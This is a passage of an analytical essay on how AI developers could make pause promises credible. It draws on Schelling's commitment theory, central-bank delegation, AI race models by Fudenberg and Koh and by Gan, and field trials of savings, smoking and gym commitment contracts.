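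Rare harms also make it difficult to pay the agent by results. A government can apply Walsh's fine regularly, but a halt-holder may serve his whole term without a catastrophe even if he is careless, and he can't pay a fine larger than what he owns. Suppose he would pay $10 million after a catastrophe but holds shares that will rise by $500,000 if the company launches. A 2% chance of the fine costs him $200,000 on average, so he has a financial reason to approve the launch. Taking away the shares would help more than doubling the fine. The company could also pay him for things it can check sooner, such as the accuracy of his forecasts of test results.

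The public may not know how cautious an agent is. The economist Matthew Canzoneri raised this objection to appointing conservative central bankers, and Rogoff replied that people can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. When an AI company chooses who can call a halt, a candidate who once stopped a profitable project to their own detriment would give better evidence of caution than one who has only written about safety.

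Under Debelle and Fischer's distinction, a board or a legislature could decide how much danger is acceptable, and the agent could choose the tests and judge whether a model meets the standard. This would prevent him from imposing his own view of how much risk the world should run. But a company that sets its own standard can loosen it when a model is about to fail, which has the same effect as overruling him. The standard therefore needs at least as much protection as the agent does.

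### Who appoints the agent, and what an override should cost

The company in the example is most likely to overrule the agent when the danger is 2%. By its own estimate, it then loses 15 by obeying him and 6 by going ahead, so it would gain 9 by overruling him. When the danger is 10%, it agrees with him. To protect the decisions for which it needed him, the company must lose more than 9 from an override, so the embarrassment of 5 in the earlier example would not be enough.

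The price of overruling the agent also has an upper limit if he might be too strict. The company would gain 14.7 by overruling a halt at a danger of 0.1%, so with a price of 12 it could escape such a halt and would still obey him when the danger was 2%. An agent who understood this would probably give way on the false alarm, as Lohmann's banker does in an emergency. Nobody can set the price of a real override this precisely, but a company could require a large majority of its board, a published explanation and notice to a regulator, which together would make a casual override unattractive.

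A slow dismissal process can also protect the agent, provided that it lasts longer than the temptation to override him. If a company would lose most of the value of a launch within three months, an agent whose dismissal takes six months is fairly safe. The delay favors caution if the model stays off while the board deliberates, but if training continues until the agent wins his case, his decision could be worthless by then.

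The person who appoints the agent should preferably not be the one who most wants the launch. A chief executive who can replace the safety officer at will still controls the decision. Long terms help, because an agent with years left in office has more reason to protect his reputation, and overlapping terms make it harder to replace a whole committee at once. Rogoff discusses both for central banks, though he notes that group decisions bring uncertainties of their own. His point about legislatures is more worrying for a company, whose shareholding directors and staff may be close to unanimous when a valuable model is ready. A slow procedure helps only if somebody wants to use it, and an outside body with a right to object could do so.

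If an agent never lifts a halt, the company will eventually find it cheaper to remove him, however high the finite cost of removal. A banker who cares only about inflation still leaves the economy running, but an agent who accepts no risk can keep a model off indefinitely, because some doubt will always remain. If each quarter of a pause costs the company 15 and removing him costs 100, removal is cheaper than seven more quarters of waiting. The company would then have a strong reason to choose a more compliant successor, which would end the false alarms but also the protection it had at 2%. An agent who says in advance what evidence would persuade him to lift a halt gives the company a cheaper way to end it than dismissing him.

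## Theory: burning bridges, automatic responses and irreversible steps

A company that hands the decision to halt to a cautious agent can still dismiss the agent if it will accept the consequences. Other commitment devices need no agent, because they destroy the option the promiser would later be tempted to use. The American economist Thomas Schelling studied such devices in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly with nuclear war in mind. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) stated the main idea as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

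### An army that cannot retreat

An army holds a hill, and a single bridge crosses the river behind it. The hill is worth 10 to whichever side ends up with it. If the enemy attacks, the army can retreat across the bridge or fight, and a fight leaves both sides worse off than if they had never met.

| What happens | Enemy's result | Army's result |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy stays away | 0 | 10 |
| The enemy attacks and the army retreats | 10 | 0 |
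| The enemy attacks and the army fights | −5 | −5 |

While the bridge stands, the army would retreat if attacked, since retreating gives it 0 and fighting gives it −5. The enemy can work this out, so he attacks and gets the hill. If the army burns the bridge, it can only fight. The enemy would then lose 5 by attacking, so he stays away, and the army keeps its 10 because it gave up the option to retreat.

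Burning the bridge works only if the enemy finds out before he attacks. If the army burns it at night and the enemy doesn't notice, he attacks, and both sides get −5. If he thinks there is a probability *q* that the bridge is gone, he expects 10(1 − *q*) − 5*q* from attacking and will stay away only if *q* is above two-thirds. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, therefore included visibility in his definition of commitment. A person commits himself by attaching a penalty "voluntarily, irreversibly, and visibly" to every action except the one he has promised.

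The penalty also has to be large enough, as in the runner's contract. Suppose a general leaves the bridge standing and announces that he will resign if he retreats. He will still retreat if resigning would lower his payoff by less than 5.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes how the Greek commander Xenophon placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine when he expected an attack. When Xenophon had to charge a hill, he left the enemy a way to escape. In both cases he wanted the other side to have the last chance to avoid a fight.

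In Schelling's example, an army that burns the bridge behind it gains because the enemy backs down. An AI developer that visibly gives up its ability to continue can't count on this, because a rival that wants to win may speed up. A rival that was racing only because it feared being beaten might slow down instead. If the rival doesn't slow down, the developer's reward has to come from somebody else, such as a cautious customer or a legislator. A developer that makes it impossible for itself to stop is much closer to Schelling's army.

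### Buying a release

Most people who want to bind themselves have no bridge to burn, so they make a contract instead. In Schelling's example, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

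The seller can undermine the bet by offering the third person a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. The third person would collect nothing from that sale, so he is better off taking the money. The bet is safer if he is hard to reach, or if the buyer has made similar bets with so many people that paying them all to cancel would cost too much. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialize in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

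An AI company that signs a contract to pause would itself want to be released from it, and could probably buy its release if the other party were a customer or supplier. A better counterparty would be someone who would lose more by releasing the company than it could properly offer them, such as an auditor whose other clients would leave.

### Automatic responses

Burning a bridge commits a person to a course of action whatever happens, whereas a threat commits him to a response that depends on what somebody else does. A threat so defined has the same if-then form as a pause promise. Schelling describes a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. The threatener therefore has to convince others that he won't change his mind, and one way is to leave the response to a machine.

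The best-known example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). The Soviet Union has built it to set off enough nuclear explosions to destroy humanity if its computer detects an attack. The machine removes the later choice, so nobody can talk a frightened leader out of retaliating. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on tied hands in foreign policy, recounts that the director, Stanley Kubrick, took advice from Schelling while writing the script. Schelling worried that without something of the kind, the Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and give them "one more chance."

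In the film, a deranged American general orders an attack before the Soviet government has announced the machine, so the machine deters nobody but still goes off.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand," to ensure it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. In the usual description, the leadership had to switch the system on beforehand. Sensors would then look for nuclear explosions and lost communications, and a crew in a bunker would send the launch order. Reiter maintains that Perimeter never gave computers the power to start a war, though popular accounts often leave out the crew and say that it did. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might make promises to one another, notes how odd it was that the Soviets told outsiders so little about the system. The secrecy makes no sense if the purpose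 was to frighten the Americans, but it makes more sense if the purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait out a doubtful warning, since somebody would retaliate even if they died waiting.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A fully automatic response would not have depended on his judgment.

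Governments seem more willing to talk about automatic responses than to build them. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to Berlin, and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling adds that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington at the time.

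An automatic pause would be much less dangerous than an automatic war. After a false alarm, the developer would have lost time and money but could restart the training run, whereas nobody can recall a missile. But a false alarm is also more likely. Schelling wrote that "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment," because an enemy who believes the threat takes care not to set it off, but no enemy decides whether a model will reach a dangerous capability. The threat of an automatic halt could still influence the developer's planning by giving it a reason to finish its safeguards before it trains a model likely to need them.

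The harder problem is the sensor. A computer can stop a training run when a test score passes a number, but the developer chooses the tests and decides when to run them, so it can avoid the trigger by not looking. Reversing the default would help. The run could stop at a preset amount of computation unless somebody outside the company approved the next stage, and the company would then have a reason to produce test results promptly. This gives up some automaticity, because a person is deciding again, but his silence now stops the run instead of letting it continue. (Governments that fixed their currencies by law tried a similar mixture of automatic rules and human exceptions.)

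### Tied hands and sunk costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make a promise believable. The first is tying hands, where he arranges to be worse off later if he backs down. A president does this by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning. The second is sinking costs, where he spends money up front that he can't recover whatever he does, such as by paying to mobilize troops.

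The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections illustrates the difference. It gains 10 if people believe its promise, and if the trigger fires (a 50% chance), it loses 15 by pausing or 5 by breaking its word. This reluctant company breaks its word and expects to gain 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Suppose a second, willing company cares enough about the danger that it would lose only 3 by pausing. It keeps its promise and expects to gain 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5.

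The willing company can distinguish itself by publicly spending 8 on something of no commercial use. It still comes out ahead by 0.5, while the reluctant company would lose 0.5 by copying it. But the spending uses up most of the willing company's gain of 8.5 and does not change whether the reluctant company will pause. If the willing company instead agrees to a penalty of 16 for breaking its promise, it never pays the penalty and keeps the full 8.5. The reluctant company can accept the same penalty, and then it will pause too.

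In Fearon's model, leaders also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either method, though Fearon notes that some real leaders evidently do. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilizing troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because the money is gone whatever happens and the army is more likely to win if war comes. When a single action does both, bluffing becomes possible in his model.

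Spending on safeguards is the closest thing an AI developer has to mobilizing troops. The company can't recover the money, and the safeguards let it end a pause sooner, which lowers the cost of pausing. If early work on safeguards reduced that cost from 15 to 4, the reluctant company would keep its promise without any new penalty. Outsiders could therefore learn more about whether a company will pause from its safeguards budget than from an equally large donation to charity.

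Reiter disputes that governments behave as Fearon recommends. He argues that they avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and that they prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to stay out. He says every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough that a member can stay out of a war without violating it, and he finds no clear violations. The lack of violations is much less impressive when the treaties are so loose, and the same caution applies to an AI company that has never broken a framework full of exceptions.

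His argument is about war, and he accepts that people will bind themselves more readily where inflexibility is less dangerous. A needless pause is far less terrible than a needless nuclear war. But the directors who have to approve the commitment device may think a needless pause looks severe because they are comparing it with an ordinary bad quarter.

### When both sides commit

Binding oneself is most useful if the other side hasn't already done the same. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post, in a culture where a signed final offer is absolutely binding. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they have no deal, although both would have preferred one.

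Suppose two bargainers are dividing $100. If only one commits himself, he gets $70 and the other gets $30. If neither does, they split the money evenly, and if both do, they get nothing. Each therefore wants to commit only if the other won't. If neither can predict the other, the only stable pattern is for each to commit 40% of the time, because committing and holding back then both bring in $42 on average. They fail to agree in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4), and each averages $8 less than the $50 he would have had if nobody could make a binding offer.

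Vincent Crawford developed the idea formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, each bargainer announces a position and only afterwards learns how hard it would be to back down. Either might turn out to be able to back down easily, so it can be rational for both to risk committing themselves. Sometimes backing down proves too hard for both and they fail to agree, although neither made a mistake.

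Two AI developers could get stuck like this if each stakes its reputation on stopping only after the other has stopped. Escape clauses can have the same effect if they let each company continue while a less careful rival is close behind, and each regards the other as that rival. Both can then race ahead without breaking their promises. Promises to stop at the same time would avoid the first problem, though each developer would still need to see that the other had stopped. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study whether developers would want to stop together at all.

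### Capacity that commits a firm to continue

Firms can also burn bridges by investing. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit asked how an established firm can convince a possible rival that it would fight for its market. Threatening to flood the market isn't enough, since the firm might prefer to share the market once the rival has arrived. Building a large factory beforehand makes the threat more believable because it gives the firm more reason to carry it out.

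Suppose each unit of output requires 6 in factory investment and 2 in running costs, and the price would fall to 5 if a rival entered. A firm that has already built its factory would keep producing, because it would spend only 2 more to earn 5. Without the factory, it would have to spend 8 to earn 5, so it would leave the market to the rival. The rival would also have to spend 8, so it stays out if it can foresee a price of 5. Even on Dixit's argument, extra capacity does not deter a rival if the firm would leave it idle after the rival entered.

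A data center has the same effect on a developer that has promised to pause. Suppose a new model would bring in 40, and its data center costs 25 to build and 10 to run. Before construction, the developer would give up only 5 by abandoning the model. Once it has paid for the building and the chips, it would give up 30. If it would lose 15 by breaking its promise, it would keep the promise before construction and break it afterwards, even though neither its view of the danger nor the wording of the promise has changed.

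A long contract to rent computing power works similarly. If the developer owes 25 whether or not it uses the machines, a pause saves it only the running costs. The contract may also be more dangerous than the building, because a developer that needs the new model's revenue to make its payments could go bankrupt during a pause. Schelling mentions a related tactic called "coercive deficiency," in which an agency spends its yearly budget so early that the legislature has to give it more. A developer that had borrowed heavily against its next model could put a regulator in a similar position.

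Developers build data centers because they need the machines, and nothing suggests that they do it mainly to make pausing harder. The data centers still commit them to continuing, whether they want that or not, and rivals can see this. In Dixit's example, a small rival may give up when it sees the new factory, but a large one may build its own, which makes stopping expensive for both firms.

How strongly a data center commits its owner depends on what else the owner can do with the machines. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that companies can tie themselves to a strategy by investing in assets specific to it, but chips are less specific than many such assets. During a pause, the developer could use them to serve customers with older models, test safeguards, or rent them out. If it could earn 20 this way, the pause would cost it 10 instead of 30, and a penalty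 of 15 would again be enough. A developer that took its pause promise seriously would therefore want the right to sublet its capacity or suspend its payments when the trigger fires. It would have to negotiate this right before signing the contract, while the supplier still wanted its business.

### What a developer could give up in order to stop

A developer can pause a training run without destroying anything it needs to resume. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms and assumes that a paused firm keeps its capability and can resume at any time. To make stopping harder to reverse, a developer has to give up something it would need to continue.

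A developer could cancel its orders for future computing capacity. Outsiders can observe this fairly easily, because suppliers, landowners and power companies all know about a large order. The step is hard to undo quickly if other buyers take the developer's place in the queue. But those buyers may include its rivals, which would use the chips to train frontier models. Cancellation also takes effect too slowly to stop a model that is already training, and it takes machines away from safety research and harmless products as well as from frontier training. If the trigger was a false alarm, the company could be short of capacity for years.

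The company could delete the model's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. This works like a fine equal to the cost of training the model again. The fine must exceed 10 to stop the reluctant company. If retraining costs 12, the company stays paused, but if better methods reduce the cost to 8, it will start again. Deletion is also very hard for outsiders to check, since a company can show them an empty disk but can't easily prove that no other copy exists. And if the alarm was false, the company would have destroyed a harmless model, along with the best material for studying what set off the alarm.

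A more basic objection is that an army can burn its bridge before the enemy arrives, but a developer can't delete a model it hasn't trained yet. It can only promise to delete the model later, and when the conditions for a pause are met, it will have the same reasons to break that promise as to break its promise to pause.

Keys held by others avoid this difficulty because a developer can set them up before training begins. It could encrypt the saved weights and divide the key among five outside holders, any three of whom could together unlock the model. Outsiders can check who the holders are and what they have agreed to do. Because the holders can reverse the arrangement without leaving that power to the company alone, a false alarm causes only a delay. Dividing the key also addresses Schelling's worry about the third person, since the company would have to win over three people instead of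 one.

The arrangement still has a major weakness. The developer needs unencrypted weights while it trains and tests the model, and an employee could copy them then. Withholding the key would not stop anyone from using an unencrypted copy, so somebody would also have to control the machines that run the model. The developer could also train a similar model from scratch, unless the holders' authority extended to new training runs.

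Schelling's smaller examples may suit a pause better than the burnt bridge. One is the time lock on a bank vault, which stops the manager from opening the vault before a set hour, even at gunpoint. The bank loses nothing permanently, and a robber who knows about the lock has no reason to threaten the manager. A developer could ask its key holders to refuse every request for the first 90 days after a trigger, whatever reasons the company gave. This would protect the decision to pause while the pressure to launch was greatest, and a mistaken trigger would delay the company by three months.

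## Theory: when rival AI developers would pause without being bound

In the earlier examples, a developer that paused lost 15 whatever anyone else did. In practice, the loss depends heavily on whether its rivals pause too. If they do, the developer loses some growth but keeps its place in the market. Developers might therefore pause without a commitment device if each expected the others to pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with the question of whether Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

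In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each developer decides only once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, so none can watch a rival and respond. Newer models let developers do both, which can make restraint possible.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability, *A*, is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, *X*, marks how much capability safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold:

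*D* = max(*A*₁, *A*₂) − *X*.

While *D* is zero or less, there is no risk. Above zero, disaster arrives at the rate

λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*),

where λ₀ is a possible jump at the threshold and φ rises, or at least never falls, as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing model stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

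Until a disaster, firm *i* earns profits at the rate

exp(α*Aᵢ* − β*Aⱼ*), with α > β > 0.

A firm's profits rise with its own progress, fall with its rival's, and rise when both progress equally. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. The alternative to racing is "pacing," in which the firms advance along the threshold at speed *g* and take no risk.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let α = 0.4, β = 0.2, *r* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years. A year of racing then raises a firm's own profits by 49% and lowers its rival's by 18%. Suppose also that the hazard is 0.15 a year anywhere above the threshold, which is about a 14% chance of disaster in a year. If each firm had to choose one policy forever, starting level with its rival at the threshold, its expected profits, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, would be:

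| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Firm races | 6.7 | 4.0 |

If the firms had to choose permanently, each would race regardless of what it expected the other to do, and both would get 4 when they could have had 5. But firms that can observe each other can change their choices. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. If one firm starts to pull ahead, its rival races at once and the first firm gets only 4, so it does better to keep pacing. Racing can also persist, because a firm that slows down while its rival races regardless only loses ground.

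### Three regions

Whether pacing or racing can last depends on how much a firm loses by slowing to the speed of safety. If it slows alone, it loses (1 − *g*)α of yearly profit growth, or 0.20 in the example. If both firms slow, each loses only (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.10, because its rival's slower progress cuts into its profits less. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two losses divide the possibilities into three regions.

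| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.10 | Only racing |
| Between the two amounts | 0.10 to 0.20 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.20 | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with the gap, the relevant figure is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

Where only racing can last, both firms prefer it to pacing together. At a hazard of 0.05, they prefer racing, which is worth 6.7 to each, to pacing, which is worth 5, even though racing brings a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Their profits don't include the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Above a hazard of 0.20, a firm with a small lead would hold back at the threshold even if its rival always raced, because the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it loses.

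Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when the danger is greater, developers are more patient, or safety research is faster. If *g* rose to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.08, and a hazard of 0.05 would no longer rule out pacing.

Firms that would pace from the threshold will pause only for a limited time to return to it after overshooting. At a hazard of 0.15, two equally advanced firms will pause for up to about a year while safety catches up. If they would have to wait longer, they prefer to race, because a long pause sacrifices too much growth and leaves them exposed to the danger in the meantime. A trigger that fires late may therefore require a pause that neither firm wants to keep, although both would have kept a shorter one.

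### What a commitment device would add

The model has no penalties or outside decision-makers, so its lessons for commitment devices are inferences. Where only pacing can last, firms have little need for a device. In the middle region, a device could help them settle on pacing when they might otherwise race. It need not be severe, because once both firms are pacing, neither wants to start a race.

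In the middle region, the promise should also depend on what the rival does. If one firm bound itself to pace whatever happened, its rival would get 6.7 by racing and 5 by pacing, so it would race. If the firm promised to pace only while its rival did, the rival would get only 4 by racing, so it would pace. An escape clause that applies when a rival races can therefore help sustain restraint, though somebody still has to judge honestly whether the rival is racing.

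Where only racing can last, both firms would have to bind themselves at the same time. At a hazard of 0.05, a firm that paced alone would get 2.9 instead of 6.7, and the danger would be just as great, because it depends on whichever firm is ahead. But both firms prefer racing, so neither has a reason to propose a joint commitment. It would have to come from a legislature or from somebody willing to compensate them.

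Nobody knows which region AI developers are in. Hassabis's and Amodei's statements fit the middle one, where each firm would slow down if the other did. But an executive who preferred racing and thought his rivals would never stop could say the same thing with little risk of having to slow down.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. But AI developers often use models internally before the public knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag of *L* years between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, rivals can't see the capability, and it brings neither profit nor danger.

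A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but never catches up because both are now moving at top speed. The rival's response therefore no longer wipes out the whole gain from cheating, and if the lag is long enough, the firm does better by cheating.

In the example, pacing at a hazard of 0.15 survives a lag of up to about 3.1 years, but at 0.11, just inside the middle region, it survives only about six months of secrecy. Above 0.20, pacing can survive any lag. Yet once there is a lag, joint racing also remains possible at every hazard, at least under a weaker test based only on whether a firm would change its plan at the start. With secrecy, firms may therefore need a commitment device even in the region where they could otherwise do without one.

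Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by giving access to an evaluator from METR, an organization that assesses frontier models. A promise of access is easier to monitor than a promise to pause, because an evaluator who loses access knows immediately. Such a promise would not help in the racing region, where firms would race even if they could see all of each other's progress.

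### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. The previous section warned that a rival might speed up if a developer visibly gave up its ability to continue. Fudenberg and Koh show that the rival would stop instead once the hazard exceeds the rate at which further development would raise the rival's own profits. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by that point, because each knows the other will follow.

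A voluntary pause can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, both firms may keep racing until disaster is certain, though they might also stop.

Firms may also suspect that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If they trust each other too little, they always race. With somewhat more trust, they can stop together on an agreed date, but each is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped strengthens this temptation because confirmation takes less time. It also makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival follows sooner.

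One of the paper's numerical examples shows both effects. Each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, which can be enough trust because the example assumes extreme danger. If news of a stop takes three periods on average to arrive, both firms may stop together. If it takes one period, neither ever stops. If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile whenever the rival seems likely to hold out. Speeding up monitoring a little could therefore destroy an agreement, even though speeding it up a lot would secure one.

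These results apply best to steps that are hard to undo, such as cancelling orders for computing capacity. An ordinary pause in training is reversible, and Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could either prolong a race or help firms stop earlier. They also consider dangers that persist after everyone has stopped. These give firms a reason to stop only if the danger is growing, because firms will bear a steady risk, however severe, whether or not they stop.

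### Promising to limit both danger and delay

A developer or regulator may want to promise both that danger will stay below some level and that safety will not delay progress by more than some number of months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that nobody can guarantee both unless safety research is productive enough. If it is too slow for any policy to meet both limits, a penalty cannot help.

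In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that multiplies the danger of every later model by *e*⁻ˢ. If the final model would have a monthly hazard of *h* without this knowledge, and the promised cap is *c*, the developer needs

*S* ≥ ln(*h*/*c*).

The worked scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the promise allows another 12, for 30 in all. The final model's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at what Gan calls the fitted productivity, so the developer needs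 at least 17.2 months of learning. If safety research were half as productive, the developer would need more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires productivity of at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value.

That minimum leaves no computing power for building the more capable model. Gan therefore works out a policy that begins with a year-long pause, during which all computing power goes to safety research. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the developer can then repeat its original research with one-eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under this policy, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Between 0.57 and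 0.69, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor rules one out.

These figures rest on judgments rather than data. The 18 months, the 75% and the year of allowable delay come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. Gan sets the fitted productivity so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%, which is another of the group's judgments. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so 0.57 is a fraction of an unknown quantity. Starting from a much lower chance of catastrophe would not change that fraction, because Gan lowers the cap in proportion. A different assumption about learning would matter more. If half of what researchers learn from early models becomes useless as capability rises, the year-long pause works only when safety research is more productive than the fitted value.

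A pause promise that sets both limits should therefore state which one the developer will relax if safety research makes less progress than hoped. It should also have an early trigger. If development continues at full speed, the danger in the scenario passes the cap in month 13, and a later pause cannot undo the breach. By month 16, pausing with the usual safety effort makes catastrophe more likely, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

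### What the models leave out

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms know how dangerous development is and agree about it. In the first example, a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.05 would race, and a rival that estimated it at 0.15 would then race too, although it would have preferred to pace. Outside tests that narrowed this disagreement could encourage restraint more than a penalty would if they showed the danger to be large, but if they showed that 0.05 was right, both firms would race.

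The models also treat each firm as a single decision-maker with no debts. A real developer may owe money on a data center, and its board, investors and staff may disagree about whether to stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms can't speed up safety research, so the model cannot show what a company gains by investing in safeguards. Gan's model includes safety research, but it assumes that the developer obeys the rules and treats the rival as a fixed deadline.

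Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models a race among several labs that each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. In its calibrated cases, total risk rises as more labs join, even when each devotes a smaller share. An agreement that doesn't limit those shares does not slow the race in this model. A promise to pause only releases could fail for the same reason, since a developer could keep it while continuing research at full speed.

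## Controlled experiments on commitment contracts and joint promises

Whoever sets the penalty for breaking a promise has to guess how strong the temptation to break it will be. Economists have studied how well people guess this by offering commitment contracts to randomly chosen savers, smokers and gym members.

Without random offers, researchers would have to compare people who signed with people who refused, which would be misleading. In the smoking trial described below, 74% of those who signed had already said they would quit within six months, against 48% of those who refused, so the signers might have quit more often than the refusers even without a contract. Similarly, if a developer that promises to pause behaves more cautiously than its rivals, the promise may not be the cause.

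### Savers, smokers and gym members

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them an account that stayed locked until a date or a balance the client had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its main attraction. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to get the offer than in a control group. This difference was about 81% of what clients had at the start.

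The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Marketers also visited another group and encouraged them to save, without offering the lock. The difference in average savings between this group and the people offered the lock could be due to chance, although those offered the lock were about six percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. The lock also didn't make clients add money. Half of them never made another deposit after opening the account, and only six of the 62 who had set a target balance reached it within the year.

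Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, recruited 2,000 smokers on the same island and offered 781 of them a contract to quit. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed or skipped the test, the bank gave it all to charity. Six months later came a surprise test with no deposits at stake. People who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom roughly 9% to 15% passed. (Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was one of its advisers.)

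The contract itself may not explain all of this. In the largest wave of the trial, if everyone who missed the surprise test counts as a smoker, the group that received the offer had about 15 more quitters than it would have had at the control group's rate. But only about nine of the people who signed passed the test. Giné and colleagues suggest that knowing about the contract may have encouraged some people who turned it down to quit, and chance may also have contributed.

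Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, studied 1,000 employees of a large American company. They paid some of them $10 per visit to the company gym for four weeks, then offered half of this group a two-month contract. Employees who signed it staked their own money, which went to charity if they let 14 days pass without a visit. Among employees offered only the payments, most of the extra exercise had disappeared by the second month. Those also offered the contract went to the gym 50% more often than the control group during the two months. In the published version, Royer and colleagues report still detecting an effect several years later.

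John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, reports the most discouraging trial, which is also the most useful for judging pause promises. John offered half of 913 people in the Philippines a savings account with fixed instalments, usually weekly. Clients who fell three instalments behind paid a penalty they had chosen when they signed. The minimum penalty was 150 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals, which was about a day's wage. Another quarter of the sample was offered a locked account like the one in the earlier trial. The instalment offer raised average savings roughly three times as much as the locked account offer did, but more than half of the clients who took the instalment account defaulted.

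| Trial | Took the contract | Average effect of the offer | Followed through, among those who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | 28% | 411 pesos more saved after a year | 50% made another deposit |
| Giné and colleagues | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 points more passed after a year | 34% passed at six months |
| Royer and colleagues | 12% | 50% more gym visits over two months | 63% kept the pledge |
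| John (instalment account) | 27% | 429 pesos more saved by the goal date | 45% completed the plan |

### Penalties that were too small

The average in John's trial combines two very different outcomes. Of the 114 clients with an instalment account, 51 completed their plan and 63 defaulted, including 35 who paid in nothing after the opening deposit. Emergencies do not explain these defaults well. Illnesses, job losses and other emergencies struck about 2.8% of the sample each week, so they would have caused fewer defaults, spread more evenly over the savings period. The contract also had an escape clause for medical emergencies, deaths in the family, moves and natural disasters, and no client used it.

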